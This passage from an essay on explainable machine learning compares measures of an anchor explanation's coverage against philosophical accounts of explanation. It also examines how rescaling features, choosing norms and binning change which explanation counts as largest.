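If we treat these explanations as anchors, we can see the problem in their coverage. "Salt under a spell" has precision 1, but so does "salt", which covers more samples. Removing an irrelevant condition from an anchor with precision 1 leaves its precision unchanged and can't reduce its coverage. Preferring higher coverage therefore means, at least partly, preferring explanations without irrelevant conditions.

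Salmon's own remedy comes remarkably close to the rule of the largest anchor. He wanted to know how to assign a probability to a single event, such as John Smith's being alive in ten years. We have to put Smith in some class of people and use the survival rate for that class. His age, sex, occupation and health matter, while his eye colour and his car's number plate don't. An earlier philosopher, Hans Reichenbach, had recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Salmon recommended "the broadest homogeneous reference class" instead. A class $A$ is homogeneous for an attribute $B$ if

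$$P(B \mid A \text{ and } C) = P(B \mid A)$$

for every property $C$ that we could use to divide the class without already knowing which members have $B$.

If all members of a class have an attribute, the class is homogeneous for that attribute. So every perfect anchor is a homogeneous class for its label, and the one with the largest probability coverage is the broadest such class we can describe in the permitted shape.

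The two rules can disagree when precision is below 1. "Income at least $40,000" is the largest anchor at a threshold of 0.90, but by Salmon's standard it is a bad class for an applicant whose age we know. Everyone in it aged 30 or over gets a loan, but only two thirds of the younger people do, so age is relevant and we should divide the class. An anchor with a relaxed threshold can gain coverage by leaving out a relevant condition.

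Even with perfect anchors, the argument from irrelevance supports only part of the usual advice. It justifies preferring a rule without an unnecessary condition to the same rule with one. But the applicant who is 45 and earns $70,000 meets two rules that have no unnecessary conditions, "income at least $60,000" and "income at least $40,000, age at least 30". Deleting any condition from either rule would make it cover people whom the lender refuses. The second rule has larger coverage, but Salmon's examples about salt and pills don't show why that should matter.

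Salmon also had to account for why a falling barometer doesn't explain a storm, even though it makes one more probable. His answer was that once we know atmospheric pressure has dropped over a wide area, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm. The pressure "screens off" the barometer, so we can discard the barometer as irrelevant. But the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock reports that by 1984 Salmon had given up on defining explanatory relevance by statistics alone and regarded it as irreducibly causal. This is a worry for coverage too, because coverage depends on which inputs fall inside a region, not on which features the classifier uses.

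### Keeping only explanations that no other contains

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) turn the argument from irrelevance into a definition. They start from abductive explanations, which are sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction and would lose that guarantee if any value were removed. Researchers usually look for these explanations as if the features were independent, and Cooper and Amgoud show what goes wrong when they aren't.

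They define the coverage of an explanation $E$ as a set instead of a number:

$$\text{cov}(E) = \{\, z : z \text{ is a possible input that has all the values in } E \,\}.$$

One explanation subsumes another if it covers every instance the other covers. Cooper and Amgoud keep an explanation only if no other sufficient explanation of the same prediction strictly subsumes it. Comparing explanations by inclusion requires no units or probabilities.

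In the simplest example, a classifier gives a positive label to anyone who is female or pregnant. The input to explain is a pregnant woman. Either "female" or "pregnant" alone guarantees her label, and because each is a single value, neither looks redundant. The example then adds the constraint that only women can be pregnant.

| Explanation | Coverage without the constraint | Coverage with the constraint |
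|---|---|---|
| Female | Pregnant women, other women | Pregnant women, other women |
| Pregnant | Pregnant women, pregnant men | Pregnant women |

Without the constraint, neither set contains the other and both explanations survive. With it, "female" strictly subsumes "pregnant", and Cooper and Amgoud discard "pregnant".

This arguably hides part of the classifier, which does check for pregnancy. As long as the constraint holds, the check never changes the label of a possible input, because everyone who passes it is female. But a hospital's records may list a man as pregnant because of a typing error, or because the patient is a transgender man, and then the discarded explanation is the one that accounts for his label.

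Another of their examples has far more redundancy. In a table of exam results, 20 features record whether a student got each of 20 questions right, and a 21st records whether the student passed, which requires at least ten right answers. The classifier uses only the 21st feature, and its output is the same as that feature's value. For a student who got everything right, "passed" guarantees the label, but so does any set of ten right answers. There are 184,756 such sets, and each is an abductive explanation because nine right answers would not be enough.

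Ordering these 184,757 explanations by inclusion leaves only one. Every student who answered a particular ten questions correctly has passed, but other students passed by answering a different ten. "Passed" therefore covers all the students that each other explanation covers, and more. It is also the only feature that the classifier uses, so choosing by coverage gives the right explanation here without any information about the classifier's internal workings. The student may reasonably want to know why she passed, but that is a question about the exam rather than the classifier.

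Choosing an explanation by its coverage doesn't always identify the feature the classifier uses. Cooper and Amgoud describe a case with three yes-or-no features where the third is "yes" exactly when the first two are both "yes". The explanations "the first two are yes" and "the third is yes" then have the same coverage, and so does the explanation that lists all three. Coverage therefore can't rule out the long explanation, although part of it is redundant. Cooper and Amgoud have to add one rule that removes superfluous values and another that keeps one explanation from each group with equal coverage. The second rule can keep either of the short explanations, even if the classifier uses only the third feature.

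Salmon's salt example has the same problem. If people had cast spells on all the salt in the world, "salt under a spell" would cover as much as "salt". An irrelevant condition lowers coverage only if some input with the right label does not meet it.

The definition also takes a lot of computation to apply. To confirm that an explanation meets it, we have to rule out every other explanation that might subsume it, and checking whether even one of those is sufficient can mean searching the whole feature space. Cooper and Amgoud therefore propose using a sample of inputs, which makes the search manageable but allows explanations to contradict each other. Suppose the explanation for a mouse is that animals that milk their young are mammals, and the explanation for an eagle is that animals that lay eggs are not. Both hold in a sample without a platypus, but they contradict each other when applied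 to one, because it milks its young and lays eggs. They appear general partly because the sample leaves out such cases.

A 35-year-old on $50,000 meets only one of the applicant's two loan rules, and a 25-year-old on $65,000 meets only the other. Neither rule's set of cases contains the other's, so we can't use inclusion to choose between the rules. To prefer the one with the larger coverage, we need some reason to value generality for its own sake.

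### Fewer things to accept

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) argues that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts that we have to accept without explanation. Physicists once had separate laws for the pressure of gases, their diffusion and how much heat they absorb. The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of moving molecules, derives all of these from the laws of mechanics, which also account for falling bodies and the orbits of planets. In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher similarly argues that a good explanation belongs to a system that derives many conclusions by using a few patterns of argument again and again.

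This idea seems to apply naturally to anchors. Without an explanation, each of the lender's approvals is a separate fact. A rule that covers more approvals replaces more of these facts.

Friedman saw that we can make a law more general just by combining it with others. We could join the gas laws with the word "and" and call the result one law, which would imply everything the separate laws do. To exclude this, he counts a statement as one law only if we can't split it into parts that we have separate grounds for accepting, so the conjunction of two unrelated laws still counts as two. Anchors have the same problem if we combine several boxes and call them one region. Requiring the region to have a simple shape excludes such combinations, as Friedman's rule does for laws.

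Friedman, who treats explanation as unification, argues that the understanding science provides is "global rather than local", meaning that it belongs to our whole picture of the world rather than to single phenomena. But an anchor explains one prediction, and choosing the largest anchor for each input separately may give a worse picture of the whole classifier.

For example, let a label region consist of two horizontal bars, each 10 units long and 1 unit high. The lower bar lies directly beneath the upper one but is shifted 4 units to the right. Inputs are spread evenly. Two box-shaped anchors, one for each bar, cover the region. But the bars overlap along 6 units, where a box 6 units long and 2 units high fits across both. Its area is 12, against 10 for each bar, so it is the largest anchor for every input inside it. For inputs at the two ends, the largest anchor is still the bar that contains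 them. The usual advice to choose the largest anchor therefore produces three explanations where two would do. A defender of coverage can correctly reply that a person who asked about one prediction didn't ask for an economical description of the classifier, but this reply gives up the argument from unification.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, raise a different problem, using Salmon's example of John Jones, a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. Kitcher says the pills don't explain why Jones isn't pregnant, because a system of explanations that always cites a man's sex is more unified. If being less unified disqualifies an explanation, then Galileo's law of falling bodies explains nothing either, since Newton's laws are more unified. If it only makes an explanation weaker, then the pills do explain why Jones isn't pregnant,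 though weakly.

Treating coverage as a number leads to the second half of this dilemma. "Salt under a spell" covers some samples, so it counts as a weak explanation, although the spell explains nothing. Ordering rules by inclusion excludes the spell but leads to the first half of the dilemma. It would also exclude "income at least $50,000, age at least 30" because a wider rule exists, even though most applicants would find the narrower rule a good explanation. Barnes (1992) also objects that unifying power can't account for the direction of explanation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the other way round, even when we can calculate either from the other.

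### Red, scarlet and "either of these"

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argues for generality in explaining a single event. *Proportionality* (2021) recounts his example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo says that "because it was red" is at least a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", and in this case the only true one. "Scarlet" is too specific because it leaves out that she would have pecked at other shades of red. He calls the redness more proportional to its effect.

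Here the value of the wider explanation doesn't depend on how many red targets there are, because it shows that the exact shade didn't matter to this peck. This defends larger anchors better than unification does, since it explains why somebody who cares about one prediction should want the wider rule. An applicant given the narrow rule "income $69,000 to $71,000, age 44 to 46" may well think she was lucky to earn so close to $70,000.

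Proportionality also limits how general an explanation should be. "Coloured" would be too general, because Sophie ignores blue targets. For anchors, the precision threshold sets this limit. But Sophie pecks at all and only red things, and most anchors don't match a prediction that exactly. The only equally proportional account of a loan approval is the whole label region, which is useless as an explanation. Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, resists this kind of overextension and warns that a perverted version of his principle would destroy all causal relations. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* goes further and argues that it is a mistake to require causes to be proportional. The case for larger anchors can survive that criticism, because it needs only the weaker claim that "red" is a better answer than "scarlet", which allows "scarlet" to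 be true as well.

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes a limit on how abstract an explanation should be. In his book *Depth*, he counts a causal influence as part of an explanation only if it makes a difference to whether the event occurs, as the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. We find the difference-makers by making a causal account as abstract as possible while it still guarantees the event. But we can always make an account more abstract by adding "or". If a stone broke a window, "a stone hit it or a blast wave hit it" also guarantees a broken window and applies to more windows, yet nobody would call it a better explanation of why this window broke. Strevens therefore requires the account to be cohesive, which means that all the ways it could be true must involve the same kind of causal process.

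A box-shaped anchor can't contain an explicit "or" and is a single piece in the feature space, but the classifier can still treat applicants inside it differently. Suppose the lender's classifier is a decision tree that splits on age first, then requires an income of at least $60,000 from applicants under 30 and at least $40,000 from everyone else. The rule "income at least $60,000" covers people from both branches, who got their loans by passing different tests. By Strevens's standard it is a disguised "or". The rule "income at least $40,000, age at least 30" describes exactly one branch. If the tree had first split on whether income was at least $60,000, the second rule would be the disguised "or" instead. Both trees have the same label regions, so each rule has the same coverage under either tree.

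### More applicants, or more changes to the same applicant?

So far, "general" has meant that an explanation holds for many other objects, which Hitchcock and Woodward call wide scope. An explanation can also be general because it holds under many possible changes to the object we are explaining. Hitchcock and Woodward think philosophers have focused on the wrong kind of generality, and argue that only the second kind makes an explanation deeper.

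One of their examples compares a neural circuit that occurs in many animals, from snails to humans, with one that occurs in a single species of snail. The principles governing the first have much wider scope, but we may learn no more from them about what would happen if we altered the circuit. Similarly, Galileo's law combined with the gas law applies to more things than Galileo's law alone, but it is no better at explaining why a particular stone took three seconds to fall.

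On their account, an explanation says how an outcome depends on other quantities, so that we can work out what would have happened if those quantities had been different. They give a rough formula for the height of a plant,

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U,$$

where $X_1$ is the amount of water, $X_2$ the amount of fertilizer and $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. The formula is no law of nature. It still explains something if it correctly predicts how much taller this plant would have grown with more water. Hitchcock and Woodward insist that at least some of the changes must alter the outcome. Any true statement about the plant will survive changes in the price of tea in China, and that gives it no explanatory power.

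An anchor has both kinds of generality, in the sense that we can read each point inside it as another applicant or as the same applicant with a different age and income. The classifier's label depends only on the features, so it is the same on either reading. But the applicant learns only that certain changes to her features would have made no difference. She doesn't learn of any change that would have altered the result. Coverage therefore measures scope and the range of changes that leave the label alone, but not the kind of dependence that Hitchcock and Woodward regard as central to explanation.

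One of Hitchcock and Woodward's requirements is that an explanation hold for all values close to the actual ones, not just at scattered points. They construct a version of Galileo's law that gives the right answer for a few chosen heights and the wrong answer for the heights in between, and they deny that it explains anything. Anchors do meet this requirement, because an open ball around an input has no such gaps.

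Another argument for maximal anchors is that their edges give some information about where changes begin to matter. A reader who knows that an anchor is maximal knows that some inputs just beyond it have a different label, but not which ones. The largest anchor for our 45-year-old on $70,000 has edges at an income of $40,000 and at age 30. The income edge is informative, because the lender would have refused her if she had earned less than $40,000. The age edge is misleading, because on her income she would have got the loan at 25 as well. The smaller anchor, "income at least $60,000", correctly leaves age out but puts the income edge too high for someone her age.

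Hitchcock and Woodward would look for greater depth by turning fixed conditions into variables. Galileo's law applies only to falls on Earth, whereas Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so we can also use them to calculate how long the fall would take on Mars. The lender could similarly state the income threshold for each age. From these thresholds, every applicant could tell which changes would alter her result, and the explanation would be deeper than either anchor. It would also describe the classifier completely, which is possible only because this classifier is so small.

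## What happens to coverage when the features are rescaled?

To draw a ball around an applicant we need a distance between applicants, and that distance has to combine years with dollars. The usual formula comes from Pythagoras:

$$d = \sqrt{(\text{difference in age})^2 + (\text{difference in income})^2}.$$

If we measure age in years and income in dollars, a 25-year-old earning $70,000 is as far from our 45-year-old earning $70,000 as a 45-year-old earning $70,020 is. Hardly anyone would call those differences equal. Before using the formula, we have to choose how many dollars of income count as much as one year of age, and the classifier doesn't determine that choice.

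The earlier coverage figure of 23.4 for this applicant was calculated at a conversion rate of $1,000 to one year. Other rates give very different discs, even with the same classifier and the same limits on the feature space.

| Income that counts as one year | Coverage, in years | Extent of a largest disc |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25 | Ages 20 to 70, an income band of $5,000 |
| $1,000 | 23.4 | Ages 23 to 70, incomes $53,000 to $100,000 |
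| $2,000 | 15 | An age band of 30 years, incomes $40,000 to $100,000 |
| $10,000 | 3 | An age band of 6 years, incomes $40,000 to $100,000 |

On a plot of years against dollars, each disc looks like an ellipse, and the table gives its full width and height. Someone who saw only the first ellipse would think that age hardly mattered and that income had to be almost exactly right, while someone who saw only the last would think the opposite.

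### From balls to ellipsoids

A change of units is a simple case of an affine change of features, which replaces each input $x$ by $Mx + b$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ is a fixed shift. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an affine change, and so is replacing income and debt by their sum and difference. The ball $B(c,r)$ becomes

$$\{\, y : (y-c')^\top (MM^\top)^{-1} (y-c') < r^2 \,\}, \qquad c' = Mc+b,$$

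which is an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. If $M$ only multiplies each feature $i$ by a positive number $s_i$, the ellipsoid extends $s_i r$ from its centre along that feature. It stays round only if all the $s_i$ are equal.

The ellipsoid still contains the input, and all its points still share a label, because the applicants haven't changed. It stops being an anchor only because an anchor must be a ball by definition. We have to look for a new ball, which may cover different applicants.

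Mullins acknowledges this in the 2019 paper, noting that former anchors may turn into ellipsoids and that comparisons of coverage are always relative to the scale of the features. Once we fix the scale, we can compare coverage between points and between classifiers. A common scale is easy to arrange within one study but harder between two, since a team that records income in dollars can't compare radii with a team that records it in thousands of dollars.

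Stretching a feature can even reduce coverage. The earlier disc-shaped label region has coverage 5 throughout. Multiplying the horizontal feature by 4 turns the disc into an ellipse 40 wide and 10 high. Coverage stays at 5 at the centre but falls towards 1.25 near the two tips, because the boundary curves so sharply there, and points that had equal coverage now differ by a factor of up to four.

### Two regions trade places

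Suppose the features are years in the current job and income in units of $10,000. One label region is a rectangle 2 wide and 10 high, and another is 4 wide and 3 high. The radius of the largest disc that fits in a rectangle is half the shorter side, so the coverage at the centre is 1 in the first region and 1.5 in the second. By Mullins's measure, the second centre has the stronger explanation.

Recording time in quarters of a year multiplies the first feature by 4, so the rectangles now measure 8 by 10 and 16 by 3. The coverage at the first centre rises to 4, while at the second it stays at 1.5 because the height still limits the disc. The first centre now has the stronger explanation, although both regions contain the same people as before.

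If the features are rescaled by a factor $s$, the first region's coverage is the smaller of $s$ and 5, and the second's is the smaller of $2s$ and 1.5. The second region has the larger coverage when $s$ is below 1.5, and the first does when $s$ is above 1.5. Rescaling multiplies both areas by the same factor, so the first region's area is always two thirds larger. The areas are 20 and 12 in years, and 80 and 48 in quarters.

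### What survives which change

| Change of features | Radii of balls | Ranking by radius | Ratios of volumes | Probability coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or shift | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| One factor for all features | All multiplied by it | Same | Same | Same |
| Any invertible affine change | Can change | Can change | Same | Same |
| Any invertible re-expression | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |

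An affine change of features, $x \mapsto Mx + b$ with $M$ invertible, multiplies every volume by $|\det M|$, so ratios of volumes stay the same. Coverage defined as a probability also stays the same under any invertible rescaling, provided we transform the distribution of inputs along with the features. If incomes are spread evenly between \$1,000 and \$100,000, the rule "income at least \$40,000" has a coverage of 0.61, whether we record incomes or their logarithms. But if we assume instead that the logarithms are spread evenly, coverage drops to 0.20, because that assumption describes a much poorer population.

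The volume column compares regions after they are transformed along with the features, and the transformed regions may no longer have a permitted shape. Boxes stay boxes if we scale and shift each feature separately, so Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, rank boxes by volume and point out that a larger box remains larger after such a change. Ellipsoids stay ellipsoids under every invertible affine change. *Geometric problems*, a set of lecture slides on optimisation, contrasts the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside a convex region, which is invariant under affine changes, with the centre of the largest ball, which is not.

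The largest ellipses in the two rectangles have areas of about 15.7 and 9.4, which keeps the ratio of 5 to 3 in any units. But an ellipsoid in 500 dimensions takes 125,750 numbers to describe, against 501 for a ball. People also can't interpret ellipsoids as naturally as boxes, which is partly why *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) uses only boxes.

Mullins's theorem that linear classifiers have infinite coverage survives any invertible affine change, because such a change turns half-spaces into half-spaces. A logarithm can break it. Let the boundary be $x + y = 1$ and take logarithms of both features, writing $u = \ln x$ and $v = \ln y$. The boundary becomes

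$$e^u + e^v = 1,$$

which is a curve. The side where $x+y<1$ now lies within the quarter-plane where $u$ and $v$ are both negative, so the earlier formula for a quarter-plane gives an upper limit on its coverage. At $x = y = 0.1$ that limit is about 7.9. Points on the other side still have infinite coverage, because we can draw a straight line between any one of them and the curved region. This agrees with Mullins's remark that a curved boundary limits the anchors on one side. (Before the change, the first side has infinite coverage only if anchors may extend to negative values, which have no logarithm.)

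Logarithms can also straighten a boundary. Doctors commonly call an adult overweight if weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres is 25 or more. This boundary is a curve on a plot of weight against height, but it is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which puts the rule in the class of most explainable classifiers.

### Choosing an exchange rate

A common remedy is to divide each feature by its range, so that all features run from 0 to 1. Sharma, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *MAIRE*, assume features on this scale, and Rocha Filho and colleagues apply it to 12 datasets "as a standard procedure" before averaging the widths of an explanation's ranges. In the loan example, this scaling makes one year equal to $2,000. Rocha Filho and colleagues also test how many artificial inputs an explanation covers, and for most datasets they create these inputs by changing each feature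 by up to 0.1. That would be five years or $10,000 for the loan, so accepting the test means accepting that these changes are comparable.

The range depends on the two most extreme records, so adding a single applicant with an income of $1 million would make one year of age count as much as $20,000. The volume of a box also depends on extreme records, because Havasi and colleagues take each feature's minimum and maximum from the data. They need these limits because an irrelevant feature could otherwise give a box infinite volume. With incomes up to $100,000, "income at least $40,000, age at least 30" is a larger box than "income at least $60,000". Assuming that the classifier treats higher incomes by the same rules, one new applicant who earns more than $140,000 makes the second box larger, which can change the explanation that other applicants receive.

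Standardising, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, is less sensitive to a single record in a large dataset, but it depends on who is in the data. With ages and incomes spread evenly, the standard deviations are about 14.4 years and $28,900, so a year of age again counts as much as $2,000. At a branch in a student town, the standard deviation of age might be only 3 years. If incomes vary as before, a year now counts as much as $9,600, and the largest disc for our applicant shrinks to an age band of about six years. Standardising measures a difference relative to the variation in this population. That makes sense for finding unusual applicants, but a difference that is rare in the population may have no effect on the classifier's output.

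Mahalanobis distance goes further and takes account of how features vary together:

$$d(x,c) = \sqrt{(x-c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-c)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance uses $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the data. An affine change $x \mapsto Mx + b$, with $M$ invertible, turns $\Sigma$ into $M\Sigma M^\top$. This cancels the change in the data points, so every distance stays the same. Coverage measured with this distance therefore doesn't depend on the features' units, provided that we recompute $\Sigma$ after rescaling. Near-duplicate features, such as gross and net pay, also no longer count almost double.

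Choosing the population still involves a judgement about how much different differences matter. Suppose age and income have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant one standard deviation above average in both is at a distance of 1.05 from the average applicant, while an applicant one standard deviation above average in age and one below in income is at a distance of 3.16. The lender's rule doesn't use this correlation, so there is no obvious reason for the second difference to count three times as much in an explanation of the rule. The anchors are also tilted ellipses in the original features, which an applicant can't read as a range of ages and a range of incomes.

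We could instead ask an expert. A loan officer might decide that $3,000 matters as much as a year. I think this is the most transparent remedy, because readers can see the number and dispute it.

The right weight for a feature also depends on who wants the explanation. An auditor looking for age discrimination would want small differences in age to count heavily, while an applicant might care more about income because she can change it but not her age. We could avoid relying on an expert by deriving the weights from the classifier's sensitivity to each feature, but each classifier would then have its own scale, and by Mullins's condition we could no longer compare them.

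### Round balls or cubes

A norm is a rule for combining differences in several features into one length, and choosing one involves the same kind of judgement. The Euclidean norm gives round balls. The maximum norm counts only the largest single difference, and its "balls" are cubes:

$$\max_i |x_i - c_i| < r.$$

In a round ball, somebody who differs greatly in age from the person at the center can differ only slightly in income. In a cube, each feature can vary by up to $r$ regardless of the others. A cube is easier to put into words, for instance as "aged 40 to 50 and earning $65,000 to $75,000".

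The choice between discs and upright squares for measuring coverage can reverse a ranking, even when the units stay the same. For example, a diamond whose corners lie 1.8 from its centre along the axes has a coverage of 1.27 at its centre when measured with discs, while an upright square with sides of 2.2 has 1.10. When measured with upright squares, the diamond's coverage falls to 0.90 and the square's stays at 1.10.

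If anchors must be centred on the input, the two measures differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ features, or 10 for 100 features. Off-centre anchors have no such limit. In the quarter-plane, for example, coverage was finite with discs but infinite with squares. Rotating the features also tilts cubes, so it can change coverage measured with them, while coverage measured with round balls stays the same.

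In the 2023 framework, Mullins separates the shape of an explanation from the measure of its size, so an analyst chooses each explicitly, whereas the 2019 radius fixes both at once.

### Bins bring the scale back

A rule such as "income at least $40,000" involves no distance, and a change of units changes only the number in it. But the original Anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues works with discrete features, so the software must first divide numeric ones into bins. Seldon's manual for the method uses cuts at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as an example. Percentile bins don't depend on units, since the same people are in the bottom quarter whether we measure income in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars. Someone still has to choose the number of bins, and that choice sets the smallest difference a rule can express.

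As Dandl and colleagues describe it, Anchors can either leave a feature unrestricted or restrict it to the bin that contains the input's value. For our 45-year-old on $70,000, again with applicants spread evenly and a precision threshold of 0.95, the largest anchors are as follows.

| Bins per feature | Largest anchor | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Income above $50,000 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
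| 3 | Income above $66,700 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Income $50,000 to $75,000, plus one age bin | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Income $60,000 to $80,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 20 | One income bin, $5,000 wide | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Coverage varies tenfold and doesn't fall steadily as the bins get finer. It is low with four bins because the cut at $50,000 puts some refused applicants in the same income bin as our applicant, so the rule needs a second condition to exclude them.

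Seldon's manual warns that percentile bins can also make the precision threshold unreachable. For example, with two bins and a threshold of 0.97, no rule for a 44-year-old earning $70,000 is precise enough. The software then returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that miss the threshold, so users should check the precision before interpreting the coverage.

In *Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (2020), Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët measured the effect of binning on three synthetic datasets and two real ones. They compared quartiles, deciles and three other methods, including MDLP, which uses the classifier's labels to find the fewest intervals that separate the classes. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, after dividing coverage by the share of inputs with the label in question. On the Titanic passenger data, MDLP scored 0.93, quartiles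 0.42 and deciles 0.33. The anchors had 2.6 conditions on average with MDLP and 4.7 with deciles.

MDLP had the best average rank, but it didn't score highest in every test. With a support vector machine trained on census incomes, quartiles scored 0.98 and MDLP 0.66. The Titanic scores were identical for all four types of classifier, so they are weaker evidence than four separate tests would be. Still, gaps this size are large enough to matter when comparing the coverage of anchors from two studies.

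Three years later, Dandl and colleagues found that there was still no established way to choose the bins. They compared Anchors, with 20 percentile bins per feature, against three methods that place the edges of a box more freely. On six datasets, all three did better overall on both coverage and precision, probably partly because such narrow bins keep Anchors' coverage low. They then used newly sampled inputs to adjust the edges of every box. Coverage and precision rose for all the methods and the differences between them shrank, but the adjustment took about 57,000 more queries to the model on average.

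Methods without bins can still depend on a feature's scale. Sharma and colleagues, who warn that a badly placed cut can hide where the label changes, let the edges of a box move continuously by replacing the sharp test of whether an input is inside the box with a smooth curve. The feature's scaling determines how many years or dollars that curve takes to rise. Rocha Filho and colleagues describe an earlier method that widens each range by a fixed step until the label might change, and that stops too early if the step is too large. For applicants aged 30 or over, the true limit is $40,000. Starting from $70,000, steps of $25,000 would stop at $45,000, and a step of $40,000 would fail at once. Their own method avoids this by solving directly for the nearest value at which the label can change. The adjustment that Dandl and colleagues use also moves in steps, which start at a tenth of each feature's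 range.

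## Should coverage count size or the share of inputs?

Changing the units can change which anchor has the largest radius but not the share of inputs an anchor covers, which is a good reason to measure coverage as a share. However, this requires deciding which inputs to count, and size is the better measure for some questions.

### Three measures, three winners

Suppose a tax office uses a classifier to decide whom to audit. Its inputs are age, from 20 to 100, and investment income, from $0 to $100,000. It labels people "no audit" if they are 80 or over, have less than $1,000 of investment income, or are 50 or over with less than $50,000. It labels everyone else "audit".

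An 82-year-old with $500 of investment income meets all three conditions, so each is a perfect anchor for her. We can't widen any of them without including someone the classifier would audit. Suppose that $5,000 counts as one year of age, that few clients are over 80, and that most have hardly any investments.

| Rule | Radius of the largest disc that fits inside | Area | Share of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
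| Aged 80 or over | 10 | 400 | 3% |
| Aged 50 or over, income under $50,000 | 5 | 500 | 40% |
| Income under $1,000 | 0.1 | 16 | 90% |

The two measures select different rules. "Aged 80 or over" is the larger rule by size because it covers a wide region, though almost no clients are in it. "Income under $1,000" covers only a very thin strip but has the larger share of inputs, with nine clients in ten.

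A clerk who wants to predict what the classifier will do with the next client should prefer the thin strip. But the 82-year-old may want to know what would happen if she inherited some shares. For her, "aged 80 or over" is the best answer because it tells her that no amount of investment income would get her audited. The number of other clients over 80 is irrelevant to her question. The same goes for an engineer who wants to know how the classifier would behave if the office took on richer clients.

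Another advantage of size is that an analyst can measure it without any data about people. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, for example, measures a region by its half-width, which an analyst can estimate using only queries to the model.

### A share of the range or a share of the records

*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) defines both kinds of size for the same box. The box is an inflated abductive explanation, which gives a range for each relevant feature and guarantees the prediction for every input within those ranges. For each feature, the paper takes either the fraction of possible values that lie in the range or the fraction of training records whose values do, then multiplies these fractions together.

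In one example, a classifier predicts a high risk of disease for patients who are at least 60 years old and weigh at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. The largest box for a high-risk patient covers a third of the age range and 70% of the weight range, or 23% of the possible inputs. If only 5% of the recorded patients are 60 or over, and half of those weigh at least 80 kg, the same box covers 2.5% of the recorded patients.

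Neither number is necessarily the share of patients in the box. Multiplying the fractions gives that share only if the features are independent. The lengths of people's left and right feet, for example, are closely correlated. A box with the shorter half of each scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 but contains nearly half of all people. A box with the shorter half of left feet and the longer half of right feet also scores 0.25 but contains almost nobody. Izza and colleagues have a computational reason for multiplying, since the logarithm of a product is a sum, which their solver can maximise.

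The fraction of possible values is also a poor guide for categories. Each of the four blood groups counts as a quarter, although far more people have group O than AB. Izza and colleagues use only numerical datasets in their experiments because this measure gives every category of a feature the same size.

### Mullins's explanation schemes

In the framework Mullins proposed in 2023, an explanation scheme consists of three explicit choices: a feature space, a class of allowed shapes and a measure of coverage.

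The allowed shapes must satisfy two conditions. Every input must lie in at least one allowed shape. And if an input lies in two allowed shapes, another allowed shape must contain the input and fit inside their overlap. Open discs and open rectangles both qualify, because we can draw a smaller one around any point in an overlap.

Coverage has to be a measure in the mathematical sense, so the sizes of separate pieces must add up to the size of the whole. Probability and volume add up this way, but radius doesn't. The largest disc in a square with sides of 2 has radius 1. If we cut the square into four equal squares, the largest disc in each has radius 0.5, and the four radii add up to 2. The coverage defined as a radius in 2019 therefore isn't a measure. Replacing radius with volume doesn't change how balls in a given space rank, though, because a ball with a larger radius has a larger volume.

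Mullins recommends measuring coverage by probability if the analyst knows the distribution of inputs. Otherwise, the usual choice is to count inputs when features are discrete, use volume when they are continuous, and combine the two for mixed data.

Mullins's first design principle, that explanations in continuous spaces can take almost any shape, lets the analyst pick one that people can read. But the choice of shape can greatly change coverage. The box "income under $1,000" covers 90% of the tax office's clients. A disc inside that box can be at most $1,000 wide, so it spans only about ten weeks of age when the scale treats $5,000 of income as equal to one year of age.

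The other principle applies when some feature has no upper or lower limit and nobody knows the distribution. Mullins argues that we should then allow only bounded rules. Suppose income has no upper limit. The rules "aged 30 or over" and "aged 60 or over" both cover an infinite area, so we can't compare them by area, even though the first contains the second. If every rule also has to state a maximum income, all areas are finite and we can compare them. Ordering rules by inclusion would also work here, but not for rules that only partly overlap.

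This makes explanations longer. A rule needs at least one condition for every unbounded feature, so with 100 such features even the shortest rule has 100 conditions, many of them on features the classifier ignores. Worse, a rule can gain as much volume as we like by widening its range for an ignored feature, so differences in volume may mostly reflect how far somebody widened that range. Izza and colleagues avoid this by limiting each unbounded feature to the range between its smallest and largest values in the training data, but this brings back the dependence on extreme records.

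A lender might want only anchors that cover at least 1% of applicants, since a narrower rule gives people too little information. But allowing only shapes that large breaks the condition on overlaps, because two large boxes can overlap in a region too small to contain a third. Mullins's theorem about which classifiers have anchors almost everywhere then no longer applies. The lender can still test its own classifier by checking which applicants have a large enough anchor, but Mullins gives no general result that identifies, from the geometry of the label regions, which classifiers will pass.

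### Balls in many dimensions

With two features, radius and area give a similar impression of size. With many features they don't. A ball that touches every side of a cube misses the corners, and a cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners. For even $n$, the ball fills this fraction of the cube:

$$\frac{(\pi/4)^{n/2}}{(n/2)!}$$

| Number of features | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
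| 2 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 52.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
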